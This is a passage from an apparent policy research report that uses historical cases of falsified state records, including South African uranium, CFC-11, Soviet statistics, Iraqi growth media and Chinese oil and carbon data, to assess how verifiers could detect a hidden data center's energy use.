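The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) attributes the initial discrepancy mainly to poor measurement of the depleted uranium, which the plant's managers had considered nearly worthless. In 100 tonnes of depleted uranium, an error of only 0.01 percentage points in the uranium-235 content amounts to 10 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched uranium, as roughly the amount needed for a bomb.

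The team therefore also estimated how much the plant could have produced. It examined logs of which sections had been running, the plant's operating settings, its product registers, and its electricity consumption since 1980. To produce extra uranium secretly, the operators would have had to run the plant for longer or under different conditions and alter all these records to match. The team found that the records agreed with one another and with the declared production.

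After the team made four more visits and examined thousands of documents, the discrepancy at the pilot plant had shrunk substantially. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concludes that the amounts declared were consistent with what the plant could have made. The team had given lower priority to a similar discrepancy at a second plant, which was designed to make uranium for power stations, and hadn't yet resolved it.

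The state under investigation had held all of these records, so the team also checked whether they were genuine. In an interview for *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, published by the American government laboratory PNNL, the inspectors recalled taking samples of paper and ink from the logs. The FBI and agencies in other countries dated the samples independently, and their results matched the dates on the documents. One inspector, who had reconstructed 15 years of operations with a hand calculator, said he had come to recognize the habits of individual record-keepers and didn't think anyone could fake them. Forging thousands of old handwritten pages takes much more work than changing a few annual totals in a spreadsheet.

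The team was lucky that the logs still existed, since the rules required South Africa to keep records for only five years. The government was also unusually cooperative, giving the inspectors access to every site they asked to visit and letting them interview staff. But it withheld the names of the countries that had sold it uranium and the shipping documents for those sales, so the inspectors couldn't compare South Africa's import figures with the exporters' records. UN inspectors later made that kind of comparison in Iraq for imports that could be used to make biological weapons.

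While the team worked, South Africa was still hiding that it had built nuclear weapons. Its declaration didn't mention them, as the Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, points out. In September 1992 the team reported that it had found no evidence of missing material or undeclared facilities. It had visited an air force range in the Kalahari Desert and found no evidence of nuclear tests there. On 24 March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk announced that the country had built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. South Africa had completed six devices and part of a seventh, and had dug two shafts at the Kalahari site for tests that it never carried out.

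The material balance hadn't revealed any of this, because South Africa had melted down the bombs' uranium and included it in the declaration. The declared quantities were correct, and the government had concealed only what the uranium had been used for. Similarly, a state could report its electricity generation truthfully but attribute a data center's share to another user.

The amount of highly enriched uranium was nevertheless a clue. Demetrius Perricos, who co-wrote an account of the inspections, *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995), said in the same PNNL interview that nobody would produce so much of it just to fuel South Africa's research reactor. He said that if the government hadn't announced the weapons program, the inspectors would have had to. However, Perricos was speaking many years later, that conclusion isn't in the IAEA's 1992 report,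 and the secrecy ended because the government announced the program.

### Illegal production of CFC-11, 2012–21

The evidence on CFC-11, a banned gas once used to make insulating foam, came from the atmosphere. CFC-11 destroys ozone, and governments agreed to end its production by 2010 under the Montreal Protocol, a treaty protecting the ozone layer. They had reported almost no production since 2006. Old foam continued to leak CFC-11, but these emissions should have fallen as the stock in buildings and appliances shrank.

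Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, used measurements from remote stations to check whether they did. From 2002 to 2012, the concentration fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year. By 2015–17 it was falling by only 1.0. Since the atmosphere destroys CFC-11 at a fairly steady rate, scientists can work backwards to emissions:

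Emissions = growth in the amount in the atmosphere + amount destroyed

One part per trillion of CFC-11 in the atmosphere is about 23,000 tonnes. The gas has an average lifetime of 57.5 years, so 1/57.5 of it breaks down each year. At 230 parts per trillion, roughly the concentration in 2016, that is about 92,000 tonnes a year. If the amount in the air fell by only 23,000 tonnes in a year, emissions must have been about 69,000 tonnes. Using a more detailed calculation, Montzka and colleagues estimated emissions of 67,000 tonnes a year for 2014–16, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes from 54,000 for 2002–12.

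New, unreported production was the most likely cause of this effect. Changes in air circulation could have produced part of it. Using climate models, Montzka and colleagues concluded that the true increase might be as little as half their estimate. But circulation alone couldn't explain why the difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had grown by 50%. Leaks from old foam couldn't easily explain the rise either, since the leakage rate would have had to double in 15 years.

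Measurements at a station in Hawaii suggested that the emissions came from eastern Asia, because after 2012 its CFC-11 readings began to rise and fall with those of other industrial gases that come largely from that region. In 2019, Matt Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues narrowed the search using data from two closer stations, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* explains that they used weather data to simulate how plumes of pollution reach the stations. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, according to a summary by Nature Asia. That was about half the global increase Montzka and colleagues had calculated.

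China's official figures were wrong, but the available evidence suggests that local producers hid their activity and doesn't show that the national government did. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* cites earlier reports by the *New York Times* and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that Chinese foam manufacturers were using the banned gas. Chinese authorities had also found and closed some illegal production sites. The atmospheric data couldn't show which industry was responsible or who in government knew.

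*A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) reported that emissions had fallen again by 2021. The timing suggests that exposure and enforcement helped, although air measurements can't prove why factories stopped using a chemical. A government that had ordered the production itself would have had less reason to close the factories.

Discovery was slow. Emissions rose after 2012, but the first paper appeared in May 2018, and the paper locating the source came a year later. According to The Conversation (2019), the monitoring networks had gaps in their ability to detect regional emissions. Much of the world had no station close enough to identify a source, as Gosan and Hateruma did.

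### Whether the state's own records were enough

The state's own records did not expose concealment without outside help in any of the four cases. The Urals case came closest, because two Soviet publications gave incompatible accounts of where a transmission line ended, and most of Reeves's references were Soviet. But he relied on a foreign delegation to confirm what the dots meant, and on balloon photographs to confirm the routes of the lines. In North Korea and in the CFC-11 case, physical measurements contradicted the official account. In South Africa, the records the state had kept agreed with its declaration, but the inspectors still had samples of paper, ink and uranium tested before relying on those records.

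North Korea's records were still useful once inspectors had an independent measurement. The state had declared one campaign, a particular batch of fuel and a specific irradiation history, so inspectors could compare each laboratory result with a specific claim. The americium dates could not have contradicted a declaration that it merely possessed some plutonium.

For an energy verifier, the closest equivalents to these measurements are exporters' customs records and satellite images. Nothing is equivalent to the dust in the glove boxes, because electricity leaves no residue in a cable that an inspector could sample later to find out how much passed through it or when. Burning fuel to generate electricity does release carbon dioxide, but the CFC-11 method would be poor at detecting it. Reported production of CFC-11 was close to zero, and the unexplained emissions added about 25% to the world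 total. A 1 GW data center running on coal power would add 7.7 million tonnes of CO₂ to China's emissions of around 12 billion tonnes, or less than 0.1%.

The hidden amounts were also large compared with what outsiders could measure, so these cases are better evidence of what cross-checking can do on a small grid or in a single province than in a country as large as China.

These cases, like the secrets that Grimes studied, all came to light, so they don't show how often similar checks have failed. A discrepancy that took as long to emerge as the one in CFC-11 would also appear too late to stop an AI project that needed only a year or two of secrecy. North Korea's declaration failed within months because inspectors were taking samples inside the laboratory.

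## When have false records been kept up for years?

North Korea's declaration failed within months, but other false records have lasted for years or decades. In most well-documented cases, managers or local officials deceived their own government, which later investigated them and kept the files. These cases are weaker evidence of what a state could do itself, because a central government can order its record-keepers to support a lie.

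The Soviet Union provides evidence of both kinds. Its government controlled every official statistic, its managers had strong reasons to lie, and Western economists spent decades checking those statistics.

### Whether the Soviet government kept two sets of books

Abram Bergson, an economist who had run the Russian division of America's wartime intelligence agency, published an assessment of Soviet statistics in 1953. Rosefielde (2003), in *Tea Leaves and Productivity*, quotes his conclusion that the Russians generally did not resort to "free invention and double book-keeping". Bergson accepted that farms and factories sent in false reports, but doubted that the central authorities were falsifying statistics on a large scale. He noted that nearly all the flaws in the data made the Soviet economy look better, and that the government at least tolerated them.

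One argument for this view was that the government needed usable numbers. Soviet planners had no market prices to show where coal or steel was scarce, so they relied on reports of output. Allen's *The Validity of Soviet Economic Statistics*, written for the CIA, says the government still distributed 700 to 800 commodities centrally in 1959. If it had published invented totals for them, it would have needed a second, accurate set to run the economy. *The Data* (Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman, 1962) says each office wanted truthful reports from the offices below it but had a reason to mislead the one above. It adds that the government, at the top, had a reason to mislead foreigners.

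During the Second World War, the German army captured a secret 750-page Soviet economic plan for 1941, which American intelligence officers later recovered. Allen reports that its figures matched those the government had published, apart from minor differences that analysts could explain. The match is good evidence because the officials who wrote the plan didn't expect foreigners to read it. But the plan covers only one period, and the comparison can test only figures that appear in both the plan and the published statistics.

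Nutter and colleagues add that Soviet figures were broadly consistent with one another and showed growth patterns seen in other countries. This is weaker evidence, because a state can also make false figures consistent.

The argument from planning is weaker for a hidden data center, because a state can leave one large customer out of its records without keeping a second set of accounts for the whole economy.

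### Omission and redefinition

Critics of Soviet statistics replied that the government could mislead more easily by withholding figures. Nutter and colleagues found that the government released almost no absolute output figures for any industry from 1938 to 1956. At other times, it left out industries that were doing badly and military industries that were growing fast. Allen also argues that a government doesn't need to falsify a number it can withhold.

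The government also changed what some numbers meant. From 1933 to 1954, it reported the grain standing in the fields instead of the smaller amount that reached the barns. If a farm grew 100 tonnes and lost 20 during the harvest, the official figure was 100. Allen notes that the government didn't hide this change, but some Western writers still compared the result with barn harvests in their own countries. The government was less open about other labels. "Silk fabrics", for example, were mostly rayon.

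An agreement that required annual energy reports would make omission much harder, because the verifier would notice a blank entry. A state could still redefine its categories, for example by moving its military computing from "data centers" to "communications equipment", and then report both accurately by its own definitions.

Totals in money were less reliable than physical quantities. Official figures put Soviet growth from 1928 to 1937 at 16.7% a year, but Bergson calculated 11.9% from more detailed Soviet data. Over those nine years, the economy would have quadrupled at the official rate but grown to about 2.7 times its original size at Bergson's. According to Rosefielde, Bergson blamed most of the gap on the way statisticians priced new products. Another economist's calculations suggested that pricing wasn't the whole explanation. An energy verifier therefore has reason to prefer figures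 for tonnes of coal to figures for a utility's revenue.

### Two lies told by the central government

The Soviet defense budget is a closer parallel to a hidden military data center. For years, the government published a single figure for defense that left out much of its military spending. Bergson accepted this figure. Rosefielde writes that intelligence showed in 1975 that the figure had been wrong for 1969 and 1970. Bergson estimated the military's share of the economy in 1955 at 10.2%. The CIA later estimated it at 19.5%, although the two estimates used prices from different years.

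In 1989, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that defense spending was 77.3 billion rubles, nearly four times the 20.2 billion previously published. Western analysts had long suspected that much of the missing money was under other headings, such as science and industry. If so, the government had kept up the false figure by assigning real spending to the wrong users, without having to falsify the total. Foreign intelligence agencies knew long before 1989 that the published figure was too low, but they continued to disagree about the true one.

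The government also falsified a population count. A census in 1937 found about 162 million people, well below what Stalin's earlier claims had implied, partly because millions had died in the famine of 1932–33. The government suppressed the results and arrested leading statisticians. It held another census in 1939 and announced a population of 170.6 million. Historians later concluded from the archives that officials had inflated this total by perhaps 1% to 2%. Outsiders had doubted the figure but couldn't prove a discrepancy that small until the archives opened about 50 years later. A 1% error in China's electricity total would be about six times the annual use of Plan A's median covert stock.

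### Fraud by Soviet managers, 1943–62

Soviet factory directors and farm chairmen lied to the central government about whether they had met their production targets. Harrison (2010), in *Forging Success*, used two sets of secret Soviet records to study how they did it. One summarizes 59 trials held during a crackdown in 1946–47. The other contains investigations by the Communist Party's control commission, which looked into misconduct by party members. The commission considered 88 of its 101 accounting fraud cases proven.

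| | Trials, 1946–47 | Party investigations, 1943–62 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 59 | 88 |
| Average number of people accused | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Largest group | 12 | 76 |
| Average fraud as a share of the production target | 25% | 22% |
| Average private gain (rubles) | 80,000 | 171,000 |

The last two rows use only the minority of cases with usable figures. Managers usually profited from bonuses for meeting the target. Missing a monthly target by 1% could cost a director a bonus worth 20% to 50% of basic salary. The average gain in the party investigations equaled about 14 years of an ordinary worker's wages in 1961, though several people might share it. In Chelyabinsk, city officials shared a million-ruble bonus for a housing program they hadn't properly completed. The next year they accepted apartment blocks without plumbing and, in some cases, roofs.

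Managers could tell simple lies with very little help. In August 1943, a tank factory in Chelyabinsk reported that it had met its monthly target, but it didn't finish the tanks until 15 September. It was then behind for September as well, so it filed another false report. The buyer could have complained but expected to get the tanks eventually. Regional party leaders helped to cover up the shortfall because it would have embarrassed them too. The fraud was probably exposed because the factory won a national prize and its workers, who knew it was undeserved, began to grumble.

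Faking records of goods that would never exist required more people. Officials in Ovruch, a district in Ukraine, needed to show that they had bought 2,000 tonnes of potatoes in 1960. The local farms didn't deliver the potatoes, but the state purchasing office gave them receipts and paid them 340 rubles a tonne. The farms promised to deliver in the spring or buy the potatoes back at 700 rubles a tonne. In spring they had no potatoes, so they paid the 700 rubles. The purchasing office could show a purchase and a sale, and the farms could show that they had met the target.

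The potato records balanced, but the farms had lost 720,000 rubles. A similar fraud in meat did far more damage to farms in Ryazan province, whose party leader had promised huge increases in deliveries. In October 1960, the province's collective farms had 2.6 million rubles in the bank and debts of 350 million. Anyone who compared the reported deliveries with the farms' bank accounts would have had reason to investigate. The campaign began in December 1958, and the scandal became public in January 1961, after the promised meat failed to appear in shops.

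Schemes like these, in which buyers and sellers were full partners, involved more than 12 people on average, compared with up to 5 for the other types. Harrison argues that medium-sized groups hid fraud best, because they included enough people to support the story but not so many that someone was likely to talk. His main evidence is a shortage of groups of three to five people among the detected cases, but such groups may have been uncommon. The shortage is also less obvious in the party investigations, where 34 cases involved groups of this size. In addition, his counts for the trials add up to only 48 of the 59.

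The frauds in the party investigations lasted 7.6 months on average. This figure covers only frauds that someone reported and Moscow chose to investigate, so undetected ones may have lasted much longer. Harrison believes most cases never reached these files.

According to Allen, those checking on a Soviet factory included its chief accountant, its head of quality control, its party secretary, a secret police officer, the finance ministry and the state bank. He concluded that only small, temporary distortions could survive such scrutiny. The frauds in Harrison's files were much larger, although investigators probably selected the more serious ones. The checks worked less well than they should have because many of the officials responsible for them wanted the factory to report success. Even the secret police officer might ignore illegal purchases if the factory needed them to meet its target.

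The managers also took care not to attract attention. In 16 cases with figures, the median false claim was 100.9% of the target, even though the government paid extra for higher output. A state hiding a data center would also want its electricity figures to look ordinary, so a verifier can't expect a false figure to look strange on its own.

Punishment was severe during crackdowns and light the rest of the time. Courts convicted 242 of the 249 people prosecuted between October 1946 and January 1947, and sentenced four to death. But four-fifths of the party investigations ended in a transfer to another job or something milder. Colleagues and bosses often retaliated against people who reported fraud. So the managers' success doesn't show that their records could have withstood a determined investigation.

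### Uzbek cotton, 1976–83

The Uzbek cotton affair was much larger and lasted longer. Soviet planners wanted Uzbekistan to produce six million tonnes of raw cotton a year. Cucciolla (2017), in *The crisis of Soviet power in Central Asia*, explains that Uzbek leaders' political survival came to depend on reaching this target. Uzbekistan couldn't grow that much, so officials added nonexistent cotton to the records.

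*Legitimation through Self‑Victimization* (Cucciolla, 2017) reports that the Soviet government paid for between 270,000 and 340,000 tonnes of nonexistent cotton a year. That was about 5% of the target if the tonnes were raw cotton, or closer to 15% if they were fiber, which weighs about a third as much as the raw cotton it comes from. The fraud cost the government almost four billion rubles from 1976 to 1983.

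The nonexistent cotton had to appear in several sets of accounts. A farm claimed to have delivered more than it had picked, and a collection point issued a receipt for the claimed amount. The gin, the factory that separates fiber from seeds, then had to explain why it had too little fiber. It could record the shortage as waste, or send a textile mill a short or low-quality shipment with papers for a full one.

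The fraud was most likely to fail at the mills, because many of them were in Russia, didn't answer to Uzbek officials, and needed real cotton to make cloth. But the Soviet government was paying for the missing cotton, so the people running the fraud had money to bribe mill managers to sign for it. The mills could then write off the shortage as waste too. In the collusion models described earlier, separate interests make a joint lie unstable, but here the lie generated the money that kept the parties cooperating. A state hiding a data center would have to use its own budget to pay foreign coal exporters for their cooperation.

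Pasilov's *"Cotton case" in Uzbekistan* lists collective farm chairmen, foremen and cotton factory directors among those punished, along with most of the republic's leaders. The investigations and purges officially involved more than 20,000 people. Investigators also pursued other corruption, so this isn't a reliable count of people who knew about the falsely reported cotton. Critics also accused two leading prosecutors of extracting confessions through torture.

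If 20,000 people had known about the fraud, Grimes's formula gives a 47% chance of exposure within eight years using his lowest estimate of each person's chance of leaking, and over 99.9% using his highest. The fraud's survival is weak evidence for the lower estimate, because the formula assumes that a leak ends the secret. Under Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader until 1982, Moscow tolerated a great deal of corruption in the republics, and complaints could reach the authorities without leading to an investigation.

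The fraud came to light through a campaign against corruption that Yuri Andropov began after succeeding Brezhnev. In 1983, a case in the Uzbek city of Bukhara exposed senior officials. Early investigators didn't expect to find problems throughout the republic, but prosecutors and the KGB, the Soviet security service, gradually extended their inquiries to the cotton industry and the republic's leadership. Comparing farm, gin and mill records could have revealed the fraud years earlier, but the available accounts of the case don't describe such a comparison as its starting point.

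The falsifiers were republic-level and local officials deceiving the central government. They kept the fraud going for about eight years, even though Moscow could have seized every account book. But a foreign verifier would probably be less willing than Brezhnev's officials to ignore a missing shipment.

### Iranian oil in Chinese trade statistics

China's oil statistics show that a false record can last even when the contradiction is public. The United States sanctions Iran and can also sanction foreign companies that buy its oil. From mid-2022 through 2025, Chinese customs data showed little or no crude oil from Iran. Yet companies that track tankers estimated that China bought about 1.4 million barrels of Iranian oil a day in 2025, more than 80% of Iran's exports.

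Much of this oil appeared to come from Malaysia. Tankers from Iran transferred their cargo to other ships off the Malaysian coast, often after switching off their location transmitters or sending false positions. Traders then supplied papers listing Malaysia as the origin. In 2024, China recorded imports of about 70 million tonnes of Malaysian crude, or 1.4 million barrels a day, although Malaysia produced only around half a million barrels a day and refined some of that itself. China's recorded imports from Malaysia exceeded Malaysian production again in 2025.

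At least 900,000 barrels a day of the 2024 total must therefore have come from somewhere else. It's unclear from the difference how much of this oil was Iranian, because traders also relabeled oil from Venezuela. Power stations with an efficiency of 40% could generate about 24 GW of electricity continuously from 900,000 barrels a day, more than 12 times Plan A's median load.

The false labels don't upset China's energy balance. The oil arrives, customs officers count it, and refineries use it, so total imports can be accurate even though the recorded origin is wrong. A verifier who looked only at total oil supply and use would find nothing unusual. The discrepancy becomes obvious only when someone compares the imports with Malaysia's production records, which are held outside China.

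In July 2025, Malaysia announced tighter controls on transfers between ships. Chinese customs then began to record much more oil from Indonesia, which imports more oil than it exports. The traders had apparently changed the oil's reported origin, much as the Ecuadorian firms changed their reported costs after the tax authority corrected their revenue.

Traders and shipping companies directly falsify the records. Public evidence shows that the Chinese government tolerates the false labels, but not that it ordered them. The government publishes the customs figures and could compare them with Malaysia's output as easily as foreign analysts do, but it rejects the American sanctions and has little reason to correct the records.

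The consequences have been limited. The United States put sanctions on tankers, traders and, from March 2025, some of the independent Chinese refineries that bought Iranian oil. These sanctions raised the cost of the trade but hadn't stopped it by the end of 2025. But China had never promised to stop buying the oil, so the discrepancy didn't show that it had broken an agreement. A similar discrepancy might have more serious consequences under a treaty that required accurate records.

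### Forged coal samples in China's carbon market

In China's carbon market, power companies deceived the central government. The market opened in 2021 and requires power stations to hold an allowance for each tonne of CO₂ they emit. The government gives them most of their allowances for free, based largely on how much electricity and heat they produce. A station that reports lower emissions for the same output can therefore buy fewer allowances or sell more.

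To calculate its emissions, a station needed to know how much carbon its coal contained. It could have samples tested in a laboratory or use a default value of 33.56 kilograms of carbon per gigajoule. The government had set the default high, 30% above the IPCC's value of 25.8, to encourage testing.

For a station burning a million tonnes of standard coal a year, the choice made a large difference:

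| Carbon value | Calculation | CO₂ (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 29.3 million GJ × 33.56 kg × 44/12 | 3.6 |
| IPCC value | 29.3 million GJ × 25.8 kg × 44/12 | 2.8 |

At 50 yuan a tonne, roughly the market price at the end of 2021, allowances to cover the difference would cost about 40 million yuan, ignoring any limit on how many the station had to buy. The first trading period covered emissions from 2019 and 2020, so a station that had burned its coal without keeping samples could no longer test it honestly.

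In March 2022, China's environment ministry publicly accused four consulting and testing firms of falsifying data or producing unreliable reports. It said one consultancy, Zhongtan Nengtou, had told clients to make false coal samples and had altered laboratory reports. It accused others of issuing false test results or approving emissions reports without checking them properly.

The ministry found these problems after sending inspection teams to power stations, laboratories and consultancies in late 2021. It had already publicized a case in Inner Mongolia in which a company had altered its test reports and removed the codes used to verify them. An inspector can expose that kind of forgery by asking the laboratory for the original report, but not if the laboratory helped with the forgery, so the inspectors had to examine the laboratories as well.

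Comparing national totals would have been much less useful, because the companies could report their coal and electricity accurately and falsify only the carbon factor used to convert coal use into emissions. Their results might not have looked suspicious, since a forged factor close to 25.8 could be nearer the true value than the official default. China's coal statistics have also contained errors large enough to hide the effect of many such forgeries.

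In 2022, the ministry lowered the default to 30.85 kilograms per gigajoule, which reduced the benefit of a forged test. It also tightened the requirements for laboratories and required power companies to upload important data and supporting documents every month. Monthly uploads make it harder to invent a sample long after the coal has burned, though a company can still submit the wrong coal at the time. Under the original rules, the fine for a false emissions report was at most 30,000 yuan, less than a thousandth of what the station in the example could have saved. National regulations that took effect in May 2024 raised the penalties to as much as ten times the illegal gains.

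## What does an unexplained discrepancy prove?

A verifier who finds a mismatch in a state's records still has to work out what caused it. In 1995, UN inspectors used a surplus in Iraq's import records to expose a secret biological weapons program. In 2003, the American government cited gaps in the accounts of the same program as evidence of weapons that Iraq no longer had.

### Iraq's growth media, 1994–95

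After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its biological weapons, and created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that it did. Iraq at first denied ever having had an offensive program. It later admitted only to defensive research by ten people, who had produced ten papers, according to FAS's *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*, a collection of extracts from the commission's reports.

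In the autumn of 1994, UNSCOM tried to draw up a material balance for Iraq's growth media, the nutrients laboratories use to grow bacteria. That December it asked several governments about sales to Iraq. According to the news agency JTA, Israel supplied copies of documents showing that a British company, Oxoid, had sold Iraq 10 tons of media in the 1980s.

Iraq acknowledged importing large amounts of growth media but said they were for diagnosing hospital patients. By its own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. In 1988 alone, a government import agency had bought nearly 39,000 kilograms, enough for about 195 years. The manufacturer guaranteed the media for only four or five years, so the hospitals could have used at most 1,000 kilograms before the rest expired.

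Other details contradicted Iraq's explanation. Opened media spoils quickly, so hospitals buy it in packages of up to a kilogram, but these shipments came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. The agency had bought only a few types of media, which suited the bacteria that cause anthrax and botulism but weren't the types hospitals use most. It had also bought a dryer that could produce particles small enough to spread efficiently as a weapon.

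Iraq called the purchase a one-time mistake. It said it had distributed the media around the country, and that both the media and the paperwork had been lost in the 1991 uprisings (Wright, 1995). *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program* adds that Iraq supported its story with forged documents.

UNSCOM presented its conclusions to Iraq in February 1995. Iraq continued to deny everything until 1 July, when it admitted producing large quantities of two biological agents but still denied putting them into weapons. UNSCOM suspected that Iraq had adjusted its new figures for agent production and media use so that they would account for the missing media. If so, Iraq was attempting consistent falsification.

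The material balance didn't reveal that Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. In August, Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons industries, fled the country. Iraq then withdrew the declaration it had submitted two weeks earlier and admitted to filling the weapons.

The comparison of imports with hospital use worked because Iraq had imported far more than hospitals, the only legitimate use it had claimed, could account for. An energy verifier will rarely have such a clear case. For instance, a state could attribute a hidden data center's electricity to homes and offices, and their total would still look plausible.

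Small discrepancies misled UNSCOM in the opposite direction. According to *'Good overall picture' provided of military weapons capabilities*, UNSCOM judged in June 1995 that the remaining uncertainties about Iraq's missiles and chemical weapons did not fit a pattern of concealment. After Kamel defected, Iraq admitted that it had hidden parts of those programs too.

### Weapons that inspectors couldn't account for, 1995–2004

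Once Iraq had admitted to making the weapons, inspectors needed to know whether any were left:

Remaining stock = amount produced − amount used − amount destroyed

Iraq said it had secretly destroyed all its biological weapons and the records of them, which removed the evidence that could have confirmed its claim. Experts who met in Baghdad in July 1998 concluded that they could not verify Iraq's declaration. In January 1999, UNSCOM reported that it could not draw up a material balance for the program because there was "no firm basis for either side" of the balance (United Nations, 1999).

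The amount of anthrax Iraq had produced was uncertain because UNSCOM had to estimate it partly from imported growth media and equipment capacity. Iraq said it had made 8,500 liters, but UNSCOM calculated that it could have made about 25,000. Since nobody could confirm how much Iraq had destroyed, the remaining stock could have been anything from zero to 25,000 liters.

American officials gave much more attention to the top of this range. *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved*, part of a US Senate review of prewar intelligence, quotes a warning that Iraq's output of anthrax and botulinum toxin could have been two to four times what it claimed. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell cited the 25,000 liters to the Security Council to argue for war. Nine days later Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors then in Iraq, told the council that it should not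 assume weapons existed just because they were unaccounted for, but that it couldn't rule out their existence either.

After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country for weapons. In 2004 it reported finding no stockpiles of biological weapons and said Iraq appeared to have destroyed its undeclared ones in 1991 and 1992. Even with control of the country and its scientists in custody, the group couldn't fully document the destruction. It later learned that scientists had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces in 1991 and had been afraid to admit it. The group also concluded that Saddam wanted Iran to remain unsure whether he had such weapons.

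The discrepancy was persuasive in 1995 because a state without a weapons program was unlikely to buy 39 tonnes of growth media. By 2003, inspectors would have faced much the same discrepancy whether Iraq had kept its weapons or destroyed them without keeping records, so it was almost no help in determining which Iraq had done.

American analysts were wrong partly because of the accounting, but they also relied on an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had invented a story about mobile weapons laboratories. Iraq's earlier lies made his story easier to believe. The UN inspectors' March 2003 paper on unresolved issues, which FAS reproduces, separated questions about Iraq's old material balances from governments' claims about what it had done since 1998, which gaps in those balances couldn't confirm.

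An energy verifier could make a similar mistake. Suppose exporters' records show that a state received 2.8 million tonnes more coal than it reported. This is good evidence that the coal arrived, but the state might have burned it in unlicensed brick kilns, or corrupt officials might have sold it. If the records are five years old, a data center that used electricity from the coal may have closed since. Electricity is used as it is generated, so the state can't have a secret stock of it left, but it could still have the chips.

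### How often honest records disagree

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states report their trade in chemicals that have both industrial and military uses. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) compares the exporter's figure with the importer's. For 2023, states declared 1,613 transfers of chemicals on the convention's second and third lists, according to the OPCW (2025). Of these, 807 were large enough that states had to declare them, and 567 of those (70%) showed a discrepancy. The discrepancies involved 89 countries.

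The OPCW works with governments to reduce these discrepancies and doesn't treat them as violations in themselves. In 2024, its inspectors made 200 routine visits to industrial sites and recommended adding information to the declarations in 108 of them. Three visits were to plants that weren't subject to inspection but had appeared on the list because of declaration errors. No state asked that year for a challenge inspection, the convention's procedure for investigating suspected cheating.

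Two countries' declarations of chemical trade can differ because one counts the whole weight of a mixture instead of the weight of the listed chemical in it, according to guidance from the OPCW (2022). If an exporter ships 100 tonnes of a solution that is 30% listed chemical, it should report 30 tonnes. If the importer reports 100 tonnes, the two figures differ by 70 tonnes. The country that made the error can amend its declaration. The OPCW ignores small differences, such as 15 tonnes of a chemical on the third list.

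Most of these discrepancies are probably innocent, but the OPCW's figures don't prove that all of them are. A state that wanted to divert a chemical could benefit from the confusion, because one more mismatch among hundreds would attract little attention.

Mirror statistics for fuel and equipment differ for similar reasons:

- **Timing.** An exporter may count a cargo that leaves in December, while the importer counts it on arrival in January. The hypothetical country with the hidden data center imports 12 million tonnes of coal a year. If each voyage takes ten days, about 330,000 tonnes are at sea at any time. Timing could therefore explain only a small part of a gap of 2.8 million tonnes, which is 85 days of imports. Timing differences also tend to reverse the following year, whereas the gap from a hidden load would continue.
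- **Valuation.** Exporters usually record what goods are worth at the port of departure. Importers usually add freight and insurance. If a transformer costs $1 million and shipping it costs $100,000, their figures differ by 10% although both are correct. This matters most for machinery, because customs officers can compare coal by weight.
- **Re-export.** An exporter may record coal as going to one country, only for a trader to sell it to another during the voyage. The exporter's figure is then too high for the first country and too low for the second. A verifier can look for this by adding up the trade of all the countries involved.

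Energy statisticians can correct for some of these differences if they have details of individual shipments. With only annual totals, a verifier may see a persistent gap and not know whether it comes from an unusual trade route or a false declaration.

### How much a flag should change the verifier's mind

To decide what a discrepancy means, a verifier needs to know how often honest states produce one. It also needs an initial estimate of how likely the state is to be cheating. The rule for combining these is Bayes' theorem:

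P(H | F) = P(F | H) × P(H) ÷ [P(F | H) × P(H) + P(F | honest) × P(honest)]

Here H means that the state has a hidden load, and F means that the test has flagged the state. P(H | F) is the probability of a hidden load given a flag.

Suppose the verifier starts with a 5% estimate that a state has a hidden load. Out of 1,000 such states, 50 would have one and 950 would be honest. The weak test in the table uses the 7% and 5% rates calculated earlier for Plan A's load in China's national total. The strong test is one a verifier might have on a small grid with good outside records.

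| | Weak test | Strong test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of flagging a hidden load | 7% | 90% |
| Chance of flagging an honest state | 5% | 1% |
| Cheating states flagged, out of 50 | 3.5 | 45 |
| Honest states flagged, out of 950 | 47.5 | 9.5 |
| Chance that a flagged state is cheating | 7% | 83% |
| Chance that an unflagged state is cheating | 4.9% | 0.5% |

A flag from the weak test raises the estimated chance of a hidden load only from 5% to about 7%. A clean result lowers it only to 4.9%, so an honest state couldn't reassure anyone by passing the test. The strong test is useful whether or not it raises a flag. If it finds nothing, the chance of a hidden load falls to about 0.5%.

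The chance of a hidden load after a flag also depends on the starting estimate. A flag from the strong test would raise an estimate of 1% to 48%, and one of 20% to 96%. Two governments could therefore agree on every figure in the records and still disagree about whether the state was cheating. Iraq's long history of lying gave American analysts a reason to start with a high estimate in 2003, but it didn't make the missing anthrax stronger evidence.

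Several weak flags can add up if their errors are independent. Each flag from the weak test multiplies the odds of a hidden load by 1.4 (7% divided by 5%), so it would take 14 of them to raise the odds at least as much as one flag from the strong test.

The strong test's 1% false-alarm rate is also hard to confirm. A formula based on random measurement error leaves out mislabeled mixtures, redirected cargoes and clerical mistakes. If honest states' records failed the test as often as the OPCW's chemical transfers fail to match, the false-alarm rate would be 70%, and a flag would again raise the estimate only from 5% to 7%, even if the test detected every cheat. A verifier should therefore try its test on countries it has no reason to suspect and count how often they fail.

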